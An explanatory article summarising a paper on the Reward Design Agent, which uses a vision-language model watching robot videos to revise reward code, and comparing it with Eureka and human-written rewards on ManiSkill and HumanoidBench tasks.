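Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates this trial and error. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and a separate agent trains on each. The language model then revises the best reward using statistics about its components and the agent's success. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods match or beat rewards written by experts on standard robot tasks. But Eureka doesn't observe the robot's behavior, so it can't distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there.

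The Reward Design Agent adds that information. It uses a model that can interpret images (GPT-5 in these experiments) to split a written instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, the model watches videos of the robot, scores each subtask and describes what went wrong. It then rewrites the subtasks and the reward code. In one case, a simulated humanoid pushed a package with its torso instead of its hands. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact that was low unless both hands touched it.

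Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 table-top tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. They measured final success and *alignment*, a form of faithfulness. To measure alignment, they had GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of each trained robot matched the instruction, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward written by | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
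|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the harder tasks, the two automated methods had similar success rates but very different alignment, so success alone is a poor test. In the package task, for example, the humanoid soon delivered the package every time, but its alignment was only 0.30. Further revisions raised it to 0.68. In a separate test on two tasks, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

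The alignment scores somewhat favour the Reward Design Agent, because it chooses rewards using one model's judgement of videos and a related model judges the result. Eureka optimises for something else. The Reward Design Agent also failed to resolve some conflicts between subtasks. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

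These results provide little evidence about learning speed. Lee and colleagues trained every agent for a fixed number of steps and compared the final policies, so a reward that was too slow would count as a failure, but two successful rewards could differ greatly in speed. Finding the reward also required a lot of training. At 50 million steps per policy, five rounds of four candidates take a billion steps for one ManiSkill task. By then the search has already produced a trained policy, so a faster reward saves time only if someone reuses it to train another agent.
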